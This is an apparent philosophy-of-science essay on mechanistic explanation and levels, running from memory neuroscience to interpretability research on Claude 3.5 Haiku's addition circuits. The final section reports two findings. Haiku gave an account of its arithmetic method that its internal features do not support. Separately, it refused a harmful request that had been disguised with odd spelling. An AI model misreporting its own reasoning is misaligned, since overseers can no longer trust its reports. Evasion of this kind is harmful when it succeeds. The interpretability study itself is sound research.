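Baumgartner and Gebharter acknowledge that such a search can never be complete, because the next experiment might reveal an exception. They also don't claim that scientists reason this way. None of the NMDA experiments, for example, was designed to show that everything that changes a mouse's spatial memory also changes some part of a proposed mechanism.

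### Parts as steps between input and output

A simpler repair starts from what experimenters do when they "change the whole". To change a mouse's navigation, they put the mouse in the pool, or change something else that starts the process, rather than altering the navigation directly.

Harinen therefore splits the phenomenon into an input, ψᵢₙ, and an output, ψₒᵤₜ. For the bicycle, the input is pressure on the brake lever and the output is the pads pressing against the rim. The cable, φ, comes between them. An experimenter can squeeze the lever and see whether the cable moves, or move the cable and see whether the pads do. Neither experiment requires a whole to act on its own part, because both test ordinary causal steps along the same route:

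I → ψᵢₙ → … → φ → … → ψₒᵤₜ

Harinen calls this "causal inbetweenness" and thinks it makes some relations between levels causal. Craver and colleagues adopt much of the analysis but reject that description. They argue that the whole is the process that leads from the input to the output. The input and output lie outside that process, so neither is at a higher or lower mechanistic level than the part. The brake cable's movement is part of the process and doesn't cause it.

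Craver and colleagues replace mutual manipulability with "matched interlevel experiments". Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The touch is ψᵢₙ, the backward movement is ψₒᵤₜ, and φ is the firing of a touch-sensitive nerve cell called ALML. To establish that the firing is part of the mechanism, it is enough to meet four conditions:

1. If experimenters touch the worm while blocking φ, the backward movement changes or doesn't happen.
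2. If they stimulate φ, the worm moves backwards.
3. If they touch the worm and it moves backwards, they also detect φ.
4. The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

The matching condition is new. Suppose that touching the worm makes the cell fire in rhythmic bursts, but an experimenter gets the worm to turn by making the cell fire continuously, 80 times a second. Saying that the cell's "activation" played the same role in both experiments would be misleading. The size of the change matters too. Brushing the worm's head makes the cell fire faster but can't kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can. A test that treated both simply as changes in the firing rate would wrongly link the brushing to the cell's death.

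The same concern arises with LTP, because researchers usually produce it with bursts of electrical stimulation that an animal's own cells might never generate. Whitlock's experiment is valuable here because it showed that the effects of learning overlapped with those of electrical stimulation.

On this account, something is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. The experiments are evidence of relevance but don't define it, so a part can be relevant even if it fails the test.

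### Spare kidneys and bicycle frames

An inhibition experiment can fail to detect a working part. Each of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself, so if a surgeon removes one, regulation normally continues. Inhibiting either kidney would therefore show no effect, even though both had been contributing to the regulation.

The philosopher Mark Couch has a definition that handles such cases better. As Povich and Craver explain, Couch counts something as a part if it is a necessary member of a set that is enough to produce the phenomenon, even if other sets would also be enough. Let L and R be the left and right kidneys and B the rest of the system. Regulation occurs if we have

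(L and B) or (R and B).

Neither B nor a single kidney is enough on its own. Each kidney is therefore a necessary member of the set it forms with B, although the person could manage with only the other kidney. Craver and colleagues find this promising, but they say philosophers still have to work out how it fits with their account of causal betweenness.

Redundancy also complicates Bannerman's 2012 result. His mice kept NMDA receptors in other regions, including CA3. If receptors there could support the learning by themselves, the missing receptors might still contribute to it in an ordinary mouse, even though mice without them performed normally in the pool.

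Fixed supports cause a different problem. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Removing it makes pedalling useless, so it passes the inhibition test. But it doesn't change when someone pedals, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Povich and Craver make the same point about the walls around the pistons in a car engine. Craver and colleagues think every known mechanism depends on stable structures like these. Researchers need other evidence to identify them, such as where things are, what they connect to and the order of events.

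### Does the repaired test work?

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the new account gives up what made Craver's original attractive, a kind of explanation distinct from causal explanation, because the new experiments test only for causes between an input and an output. Tapping a worm's head changes the input. To change the phenomenon itself, they say, one would have to change how the worm responds to taps, for example by rewiring its brain.

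This is a fair description of the experiments, but it doesn't make parts and causes the same thing. The firing of the nerve cell is causally related to the touch and the backward movement, but it is still a part of the whole process between them. The new account does drop the idea that constitutive relevance needs a different kind of evidence from causes.

Their second objection is more damaging. The new test can show that something is a part but not that it isn't one, so we can't use it to reject an explanation that includes bystanders. Extra blood flow during a mental task is a standard example. It appears in recordings, but on Craver's view blocking it wouldn't stop the task, and Craver used the original criterion to exclude it. Yet on Craver and colleagues' reading of that criterion, something is irrelevant only if it fails in both directions. Blood flow fails in only one, so the criterion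 would leave its status undecided.

Baumgartner and Casini also imagine a case in which something passes the new test although it never carries the input's influence to the output. In this case, the input always activates another component, ω, and the roles of φ and ω depend on background conditions.

| Background | How the system works | Experiment that φ passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | φ is always active, and the output needs both φ and ω | Blocking φ stops the output |
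| Second | The input doesn't affect φ, but φ can produce the output | Stimulating φ produces the output |
| Third | The input activates φ and ω, but only ω affects the output | φ is active when the input produces the output |

If researchers did each experiment in a different background, φ would pass all of them, and its activity would match as well. But the input does not affect the output through φ in any background.

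Requiring all the experiments to share one background would rule out this case, since φ doesn't pass all three in any single background. Craver's original wording suggested this requirement by referring to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". But the requirement is hard to meet in practice. The evidence on the NMDA receptor came from rats with a drug in their brains, mice that lacked a gene and rats that had learned to avoid a shock. Combining these results assumes that the receptor does the same job in all these animals, which is part of what Bannerman's later work questions.

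The bicycle bracket remains the most awkward case. Craver and colleagues say it is causally between the pedalling and the movement because it belongs to an event between them, the turning of the spindle. Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket can't be a causal step between pedalling and movement. In their view, it is more like the oxygen that lets a match start a forest fire. If we count such standing conditions as parts, gravity and mild weather are also parts of the bicycle's mechanism.

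We could exclude gravity by requiring a part to be inside the system, as Craver's 2007 criterion did. Craver and colleagues dropped that requirement partly because some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, don't belong to any clearly bounded object. The requirement works for a bicycle because we can say what belongs to it before we know how it works, but for a riverbank, deciding what is inside the mechanism is part of identifying its working parts.

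## Does the lowest level reached do all the explaining?

The philosopher John Bickle thinks that once researchers have found the parts of a mechanism, and the parts of those parts, they often no longer need the levels in between to explain behaviour. He calls his position "ruthless reductionism" and bases it on experiments that change a molecule in an animal's brain and then measure what the animal remembers.

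### From molecules to memory

*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle 2021) contrasts Bickle's view with Craver's account of how a rodent finds a hidden platform. For Craver, the receptor explains the change in the synapse, the synapse explains the spatial map, and the map explains the swimming. Bickle would call the molecules a mechanism of the swimming itself if the right set of experiments confirmed the link. In these experiments, researchers change one molecule in a living animal and test the animal on a task used as a measure of some mental capacity. If the behaviour changes as predicted, they look for further molecules in the same pathway.

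In *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) summarise the role this view originally gave the intermediate levels. Studying circuits and information processing might help researchers find the molecular mechanism. Once they have found it, the explanation goes directly from the molecules, through the nerve pathways to the muscles, to the behaviour. Bickle claims only that we don't need cells and networks to explain the behaviour these experiments measure. He doesn't deny that they exist or that they may explain other things.

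His main example is CREB, a protein that helps to switch genes on and off. In 1990, Pramod Dash and colleagues blocked CREB-like proteins in nerve cells from a sea slug. The connections between the cells could still grow stronger, but only for a short time. Four years later, Roussoudan Bourtchouladze and colleagues found a similar pattern in mice that lacked two forms of CREB. The mice did well on short-term memory tasks but badly on long-term versions of them. Slugs and mice have very differently organised nervous systems, so a reductionist can argue that the molecule they share explains the common pattern better than anything at the levels above it.

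CREB also affects which neurons store a memory. In 2007, Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to give extra CREB to about 15% of the neurons in the lateral amygdala, a brain region that mice need for learning to fear a sound. They then trained the mice to associate a tone with an electric shock. According to *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, they played the tone again 24 hours later and examined the mice's brains shortly afterwards. A green fluorescent protein marked the neurons with extra CREB, and newly made RNA from the gene *Arc* showed which neurons had just been active.

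Earlier recordings suggested that about a quarter of these neurons take part in any one such memory. If CREB made no difference, we would expect just under 4% of the neurons (0.15 × 0.25) to both carry the extra gene and take part. But neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as their untreated neighbours to have been active. Neurons given a faulty gene that interfered with CREB were only a twelfth as likely as their untreated neighbours to have been active.

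We can estimate how much this changes the memory's location. Suppose the memory still occupies a quarter of the neurons, and let q be the chance that an untreated neuron takes part. If treated neurons are three times as likely to do so, then

0.15 × 3q + 0.85q = 0.25,

so q is about 0.19 and a treated neuron's chance is about 0.58. The treated neurons would then make up about 35% of the neurons in the memory, although they are only 15% of the population.

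A later experiment tested whether the memory depended on these neurons. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009) reports that killing them after training blocked the fear, but killing a similar share of neurons at random did not. The loss was permanent, which suggests that the researchers erased the memory.

Bickle also appeals to how such scientists write. Bourtchouladze and colleagues, for example, call CREB a component of memory consolidation and don't mention any intermediate mechanism. This is weak evidence, because someone who says that smoking causes cancer doesn't deny that the smoke first damages cells in the lungs. Bickle accepts that conclusions drawn from published wording are open to revision. The experiments support his view much better.

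### What CREB needs around it

Bechtel objects that researchers who look only at molecules are likely to credit them with too much. He compares ruthless reductionists to earlier geneticists who claimed to have explained a trait as soon as they found a gene for it, and overlooked the other genes and environmental conditions the trait required.

Bickle's account might overlook the competition between neurons in the amygdala experiments. *CREB regulates excitability and the allocation of memory to subsets of neurons* (Zhou, Won and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that changing CREB leaves the total number of neurons in a memory the same. Extra CREB therefore seems to give a neuron an advantage over its neighbours. If every neuron had the same extra amount and the total stayed fixed, each would still have a one-in-four chance of taking part. To explain why a particular neuron joined the memory,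 we need to know about the CREB inside it, the other neurons, and how they compete.

Zhou and colleagues also investigated how CREB provides this advantage. They gave about 20% of the neurons extra CREB and a fruit-fly receptor that let them silence those neurons temporarily. Mice freeze at the tone if they remember the shock. Silencing the neurons before the test reduced freezing from 65% of the time to 41%, but silencing a similar share of neurons without extra CREB had no effect. Silencing the CREB-rich neurons at the test also made no difference if the researchers had already silenced them during training, so extra CREB biased where the memory was stored only if the neurons could fire while the mouse was learning.

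In slices of brain tissue, 36 of 58 neurons with extra CREB fired more than six times in response to a standard electric current, compared with 12 of 64 control neurons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that CREB makes neurons more excitable, so they are more likely to fire during training and to have their connections strengthened. This explanation relies on the cell and the circuit, which Bickle considers dispensable.

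In another experiment, they trained mice to fear the tone, gave them the virus, and then trained them to avoid a taste. Silencing the treated neurons impaired the memory of the taste but not of the tone. The molecule and the brain region were the same for both memories, so the difference depended on when the extra CREB arrived and what the mice learned next.

Researchers also needed to know much about the brain's organisation before they could design these experiments. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, point out that psychology and the study of brain systems gave reductionist researchers a target for their interventions. They defend reductionist methods as essential, but deny that the results fully explain memory.

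Bickle could reply that this knowledge was only a guide and that we can discard it once we have found the molecules. That may be true of the history of the research, but we can't discard the competition among neurons, because it is part of how CREB has its effect. He could also include the competition in the molecular account, since neurons compete by sending molecules to one another. The account would then describe the circuit's organisation in molecular terms, and he would have little left to dispute with the mechanists.

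### Can we do without levels?

By 2022, Bickle had moved away from his earlier position. He and his co-authors accept that studying components one at a time can miss important causes, and they propose dropping the idea of levels.

Their main example is how mice link two memories. A mouse explores one place, A, and five hours later explores another, B. Two days later, it receives a shock in B. It then freezes in A as well, although it was never shocked there. If the visits are a week apart, it freezes only in B. A team that included De Sousa and Silva traced this time limit to CCR5, a receptor that reduces CREB activity and makes neurons less excitable. Between 6 and 24 hours after learning, CCR5 becomes highly active in the neurons that store the first memory, which makes them less likely to help store the next one. Mice without the receptor linked memories formed a week apart.

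The team also mounted tiny microscopes on the animals' heads and watched more than 300 neurons in each mouse. Without CCR5, the groups of neurons active in the two places still overlapped at longer intervals. This let the researchers relate a change in a molecule to changes in a circuit and in behaviour. Bickle and colleagues conclude that we should picture the animal as one system, with molecules inside cells, cells inside networks and networks inside the animal, all interacting on a single plane.

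In one thought experiment, an experimenter removes CCR5, which should increase memory linking, but also artificially prevents the two groups of neurons from overlapping. The mice would presumably not link the memories. If we think in levels, a cause at the level of cells seems to overrule one at the level of molecules. On the new picture, there is no puzzle, because the experimenter has intervened on one system in two ways.

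Craver and Bechtel could accept this description of the experiment, since they already deny that causes run downwards from wholes to their own parts. The new picture also still places molecules inside cells and cells inside networks, which is the relation that defines mechanistic levels. Dropping the word "level" doesn't settle whether molecules alone explain memory linking. Bickle and colleagues say the explanation is more complete because it covers the receptor, the neurons' excitability, the overlap and the behaviour. This is much closer to the mechanists' view than to Bickle's claim that the molecular pathways suffice.

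### Stopping at chemistry

Bechtel has moved some way towards the reductionists. Machamer and colleagues let investigators' interests and resources decide where an explanation bottoms out. Bechtel argues for a less flexible rule in a 2022 paper in the collection *Evidence for reductionist or anti-reductionist approaches of mental processing* (Strappini, Couch and colleagues 2024). He holds that an explanation should go down to the level where the parts do the work that accounts for the features of the phenomenon. For muscle contraction, this is the level at which the protein myosin binds to the protein actin and pulls on it. For information processing in the brain, it is the chemistry of the signals between neurons.

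He thinks many cognitive scientists treat neurons as electrical switches and end their explanations at the wiring. If chemical transmitters only switched neurons on and off, one or two would be enough, but mammalian brains have more than twenty small-molecule transmitters and over a hundred made from short chains of amino acids. Many of them alter the receiving cell's chemistry or the activity of its genes. Dopamine and serotonin can change how a circuit processes information while its connections stay the same, so we can't predict what the circuit will do from a wiring diagram alone.

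Bechtel concedes that many explanations of cognition have stopped too soon, and he calls the appeal to components a fundamentally reductionist feature of mechanistic explanation. But he adds that mechanistic explanations also depend on how the parts are organised and where the mechanism is situated, so they don't fit Bickle's ruthless reductionist model. The explanation ends at chemistry but also includes the levels above it.

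In another paper in Strappini and colleagues' collection, Daniel Burnston defends reduction against an argument from context. A neuron may do different things depending on what is happening elsewhere, and anti-reductionists infer that we can't explain the whole by its parts. Burnston replies that the inference fails if a mechanism changes what the neuron does, and that neuroscientists often find one. Dopamine's effect on a circuit could be an example, since we can trace which cells release it and how other cells respond.

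Burnston grants that context changes the parts, but not that this makes the whole irreducible. His argument is a good reason to keep looking for mechanisms when parts behave inconsistently. It doesn't show that the lowest level is enough, because explaining the dopamine signal also requires looking outside the circuit for what caused the dopamine's release.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave a more general reason to doubt that higher levels do any work of their own. His exclusion argument concerns mental causes. Suppose that someone's thirst makes them reach for a glass of water. Kim argues that we can't hold all of the following:

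1. The thirst causes the movement.
2. The thirst is not identical to any physical event, although a brain event realises it, meaning that the brain event is enough to bring the thirst with it.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause, distinct from the first and acting at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets each kill a man at the same moment.
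5. The movement is not overdetermined in this way.

The movement is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain event. If the thirst is distinct from that brain event, it adds nothing to the cause of the movement. Kim's solution was to identify mental states with physical ones where possible, and to accept that any others have no effects.

The exclusion argument seems to apply outside the mind too. When an action potential reaches the end of a nerve fibre, the fibre releases transmitter. But the action potential consists of ions crossing a membrane, and their movement seems to be enough to cause the release. If the action potential is something distinct from that movement, then according to the argument it has no effects.

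### What makes a difference?

One reply, which Christian List and Peter Menzies developed in 2009, is that a cause must make a difference to its effect, and a sufficient condition may not. On their account, C makes a difference to E if E would happen with C but not without it.

Let A be the arrival of an action potential, I the exact movement of ions that realises it on one occasion, and R the release of transmitter. Then:

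- If A happens, R happens. If A doesn't happen, R doesn't happen.
- If I happens, R happens. But if I doesn't happen, R may well happen anyway, because slightly different ions could cross the membrane and produce the same change in voltage.

So the release depends on the action potential, but not on exactly which ions moved where. Even if a patch of membrane had only 1,000 sodium channels and needed 500 of them to open, any of about 10²⁹⁹ combinations would suffice.

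List and Menzies accept that the lower-level event, rather than the higher-level one, is sometimes the difference-maker. For example, if an effect depends on which transmitter a neuron releases, as Bechtel says it often does, then "the neuron sent a signal" is too coarse a description of the cause.

Experiments on memory show how researchers can test this. In 2014, Adelaide Yiu and colleagues made amygdala neurons more excitable by several methods, including some that didn't rely on extra CREB, and these neurons too were more likely to join the memory. Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues also found that both CREB and excitability affect which neurons encode a fear memory (*Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, 2016). Excitability therefore appears to matter however it is produced, which is a good reason to cite it even when we know which molecules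 produced it in a particular case.

A follower of Kim can accept all this and say that it concerns only how we describe causes. The ions still produce the release, and "action potential" is a convenient name for any movement of ions that would have done the same. Voltage is also a physical quantity, so saying that the release depends on voltage rather than on particular ions may only be a less detailed physical description.

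The strength of this objection depends on which relation we mean by "level". In Povich and Craver's terms, an action potential and the whole organised movement of ions are two descriptions of the same thing. In this case, the difference-making reply does seem to support only a higher-level description. But the choice of description is not arbitrary, because it is a fact about the neuron that changing the voltage would change the release and swapping the ions would not.

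The other relation is between the whole and a single part. No single ion can make the fibre release transmitter, so the action potential has an effect that none of its parts has alone. Kim accepted that wholes can have such effects, and pointed out that a ten-kilogram table has causal powers that none of its smaller parts has. The exclusion argument is about two properties of the same whole, such as being thirsty and being in a certain brain state. It doesn't imply that the powers of wholes belong to their smallest parts, so it doesn't threaten every higher mechanistic level, even without the difference-making reply.

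### Are the levels identical?

Mechanists can avoid the exclusion problem by saying that the action potential just is the organised movement of ions, which leaves only one cause. But Peter Fazekas and Gergely Kertész argued in 2011 that this identity commits them to reduction.

Fazekas and Kertész argue that a mechanistic explanation succeeds only if the mechanism as a whole does the very same thing as its organised parts. If the parts together did something else, describing them wouldn't explain what the whole does. A causal connection at the higher level must therefore be identical to causal connections at the lower level, and showing this requires something much like Nagel's bridge laws. They conclude that mechanists can't give higher levels any more autonomy than ordinary reductionists do.

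This is a strong objection to the view that a whole has causal powers beyond those of its organised parts. Povich and Craver's view of wholes and parts already rules out such powers. The objection is weaker against Bechtel's modest autonomy, which requires only that research on higher levels supplies facts that research on the isolated parts does not.

Identity also doesn't favour the lower level, because it is symmetric. If the action potential is identical to an organised movement of ions, the identity alone gives us no reason to prefer either description. The lower-level description also includes the organisation, so an identity between the whole and all its parts working together doesn't imply that facts about the parts in isolation would explain the whole.

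In *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, Molina Marchese (2026) argues that mechanists are committed to a stronger claim, that explaining a mental state requires finding recurring types of mechanism and identifying the state with them. This identity is between kinds, so it covers every case. An identity between particular events might hold for one person's thirst today without telling us anything about thirst in other people or animals.

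Mechanists need recurring kinds, since otherwise neuroscientists couldn't apply what they learned from one mouse to another. But recognising a kind of receptor is different from identifying a kind of mental state with a kind of mechanism. Molina Marchese himself notes that multiple realisation traditionally blocks identities between types. Mechanists can accept that several kinds of mechanism produce the same phenomenon, and can explain each case by the mechanism present in it. This would commit them to identity in each case, but not to a single lower-level kind that replaces the higher-level one.

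### Which parts, and how much detail?

If neither the lowest nor the highest level is always the right one to cite, mechanists need a way to choose. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they haven't provided one. She compares four models of how a neuron that receives transmitter at one end comes to release transmitter at the other. All four include organised parts that change in regular ways, but only one seems to be a good explanation.

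| Model | How it connects input to output | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Channels open, sodium enters, a pulse travels along the fibre, calcium enters and the cell releases transmitter | Nothing |
| Side effect | The input makes the membrane vibrate slightly, and calcium entry follows | The vibration doesn't cause what follows |
| Quarter-neurons | Each quarter of the neuron changes the state of the next | It divides the neuron in the wrong places |
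| Atoms | Every atom moves according to physical laws | It has far too much detail |

Mechanists say explanations should cite causes, divide systems into their proper parts and describe them at the right level. Franklin-Hall calls these requirements promissory notes because mechanists don't explain them well enough to rule out bad models.

Their best replies concern detail. David Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011 that a model explains more as more of its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts and causes. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, describes Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection to the idea that more detail is always better. Some models in neuroscience explain why a circuit performs a certain computation by showing that the computation encodes information efficiently, without describing the circuit's mechanism. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had meant only relevant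 details. They hold that relevance depends on the contrast we want to explain. The change in voltage may be enough to explain why a neuron released transmitter instead of staying silent, but explaining why it did so a fraction of a millisecond late may require the speed at which its channels opened.

Arnon Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that omitting detail can also improve an explanation by making the organisation visible. They discuss network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in many systems. In one common motif, X switches on Y, and Z switches on only when X and enough Y are both present. If Y builds up towards a maximum M at a rate set by α, its amount after time t is M(1 − e^(−αt)). If Z needs an amount K, it switches on after a delay of

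T = (1/α) ln[M/(M − K)].

When K is half of M, the delay is (ln 2)/α, which is the half-life of Y. If the half-life is 20 minutes, a 10-minute signal from X has no effect on Z. The motif therefore filters out brief signals, whatever molecules X, Y and Z are. Adding their chemical structures would explain why α has the value it does, but would make it harder to see why brief signals have no effect.

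These replies deal fairly well with the model that follows every atom, because most of its details make no difference to whether the neuron releases transmitter and can be left out. But the replies don't exclude quarter-neurons, which do make a difference. Blocking any quarter would prevent the release, stimulating that quarter would normally cause it, and recordings would show the quarter changing as the pulse went by. A quarter-neuron therefore passes the experimental tests for a working part.

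A mechanist can say that we can answer more questions with the textbook model. For example, we can use it to predict that a drug that blocks calcium channels would stop the release without stopping the pulse, whereas the model with four quarters gives no reason to expect this. But that favours the textbook parts only if we want to know about such drugs. Neuroscientists who calculate how a pulse travels often divide a nerve fibre into short segments, because for that problem it matters how much current passes from each segment to the next.

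## What are the parts and levels of a trained neural network?

An engineer can list the parts of an artificial neural network before anyone has trained it. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that programmers normally fix the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and how the neurons connect. A transformer's attention heads are also on this list. Training doesn't change the list, even though the network can do nothing useful beforehand and may be able to translate Chinese afterwards, so the list can't explain what the network has learned. A list of all the trained weights would let us calculate every output, but it has the same fault as Franklin-Hall's example of a model that tracks every atom in a neuron.

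Kästner and Crook separate the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that training produces. For them, a working part is anything that does a particular job in the trained network, whether or not it matches a component the programmers specified. They recommend looking for these parts the way biologists do, by decomposing, localising and recomposing.

Their main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to curves, and traced the connections back towards the image to see how these neurons work. Neurons near the input respond to small striped patterns at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into curves. The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 weights. To check that the neurons were not just recognising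 a few curved objects, Olah and colleagues showed the network artificial images, and found that the neurons responded to curves of any colour. One of them then recomposed the circuit by setting the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

No programmer had specified this circuit, although its smallest parts were still neurons. In language models, even single neurons are often the wrong parts.

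### Why neurons are seldom the working parts

Features are patterns of activity that seem to represent some property of the input or task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how one feature is often spread over many neurons, and how one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is "superposition", where a network represents more features than it has neurons.

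A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that two neurons have to record whether a text is about cooking, chess or tax, and that their activity can be negative as well as positive. The network could use these three patterns:

cooking = (1, 0)

chess = (−1/2, √3/2)

tax = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later neuron detects a topic by using that topic's pattern as its weights and setting any negative total to zero. If the text is only about chess, the chess neuron gives 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. The cooking and tax neurons each get −1/2, which becomes zero, so the two earlier neurons are enough to distinguish three topics.

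The trick relies on the topics rarely occurring together. For a text about both chess and tax, the activity is (−1, 0), and each of the two checks gives only 1/2. If all three topics occur, the patterns cancel and every check gives zero. But most features are absent from most texts, so a network can usually tolerate these errors.

In this example, the first neuron takes part in all three features, and the features for chess and tax each need both neurons. An experimenter who silenced the first neuron would disturb all three features at once and learn little about any one of them. The mechanistic account allows one thing to be a part of several mechanisms, so the neurons may still be parts at some lower level. But we need a way to find the features other than silencing single neurons.

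### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activity of the first. Let x be the list of activities at some point in the original network. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is a proposed feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the pattern of activity that goes with it. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this quantity as small as possible:

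|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty for having many features active at once, and λ sets its weight. Researchers also limit the size of the columns of W₂, because shrinking f and enlarging W₂ would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the copy. An autoencoder with three features, trained on enough activity from the two neurons above, could recover cooking, chess and tax, because it could then rebuild the neurons' activity on most texts with a single active feature.

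Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. These features are only proposed parts of the network. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the network's activity accurately with few features active at a time, and the network itself may not use those features. Researchers also choose the number of features in the autoencoder, called the size of its "dictionary".

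Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what the neurons in each layer add to the network's running state, rather than copying activity at one point. Each of its features reads that state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Because the features stand in for the neurons, researchers can follow the effect of one feature on the next. The largest transcoder they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them, or fewer than one in 100,000, are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

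### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the transcoder to study several of Haiku's abilities. Two-digit addition is the easiest to check, because researchers can see how a feature responds to all 10,000 possible sums.

The phenomenon is that Haiku outputs 95 after the text "calc: 36+59=". Decomposing it reveals separate pathways that run at the same time:

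- The ones-digit pathway starts with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate a feature for adding 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
- The size pathway starts with features for the rough size of each number. These activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of intermediate precision. The network combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The size pathway can therefore be quite rough, and the network doesn't have to carry a 1 from one column to the next. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, but its features during the sum showed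 no sign of that method.

The next step down is to take one pathway and ask how its parts work. It seems wasteful to have a separate feature for 6 + 9, when a feature for "the sum ends in 5" could respond to all the right pairs directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why it can't. Before a feature applies its threshold, it adds up contributions from its inputs. If u(a) is the contribution from the first digit, v(b) the contribution from the second and c a constant, then the total is

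g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.

It follows that, for instance,

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4).

Suppose we want a feature that is active (g is above zero) exactly when the digits add up to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for one particular pair avoids this problem, because if each matching digit contributes 1 and c is −1.5, the feature is active only when both digits match. The network can therefore recognise particular pairs first and then group those with the same result. This is a good mechanistic explanation of the pathway's organisation because it follows from what the parts can and can't do.

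### Testing the addition circuit

To test the pathways, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original network, usually by setting the activity of a group of features to the negative of its normal value.

| Features suppressed | What happened to the pathways | Haiku's output |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The ones-digit pathway weakened, and the size pathway stayed mostly intact | 98 |
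| Second number ends in 9 | The same | 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size pathway weakened, and the ones-digit pathway was unaffected | Not reported separately |
| Adding 6 and 9 | The sum lost its exact last digit | Spread over a range of about 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact outputs. If the output of 98 meant that the network had used the 9 twice, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, then suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The stronger evidence is that each pathway can be disturbed while the other continues.

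These are inhibition experiments, but they have an additional weakness. A feature's activity is never negative in normal use, so setting it below zero puts the network in a state it would not otherwise reach. Such evidence is doubtful under Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires the activity in an experiment to be of the same kind and within the same range as normal activity.

Another experiment comes closer to meeting the condition. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts with no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which Haiku had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The network uses the new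 feature in other sums.

The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Haiku was predicting the minute at which an observation ended. So one part can work in several mechanisms, and its contribution depends on the other parts of each mechanism. After "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9 but also activate features that represent 9 as a step towards 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. We can't work out the role of the 4 + 5 features by looking only inside them, just as we couldn't tell what a heart does for the body from its muscle fibres alone.

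### Where the account of addition stops

The features belong to the transcoder, which is only a substitute for Haiku's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder for Haiku had an average error of 21.7% in reproducing what the neurons add to the running state. They also tested a substitute running on its own, for a smaller, 18-layer model. They left out tokens that were easy to predict, and the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the remaining cases.

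To study a particular text, the researchers add "error terms" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this match can't show that the two work in the same way, because the correction guarantees it. The error terms themselves are unexplained. In one case, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly everything the researchers could trace back to the words of the request was an error term, so they couldn't find out what led to the refusal.

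A better check is to make the same change in the substitute and the original and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects are reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The differences then grow from layer to layer, so short steps in the account are more reliable than long chains.

The method also doesn't explain why attention heads draw more on some earlier tokens than others. It copies these amounts from the original network and treats them as given. For the sum, we can therefore follow information from 36 and 59 to the equals sign but can't explain why the heads moved it there. The omission matters more in other cases, such as when Haiku chose "1945" from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War. The account showed that Haiku had copied the letter beside the correct answer, but not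 how it had identified that answer.

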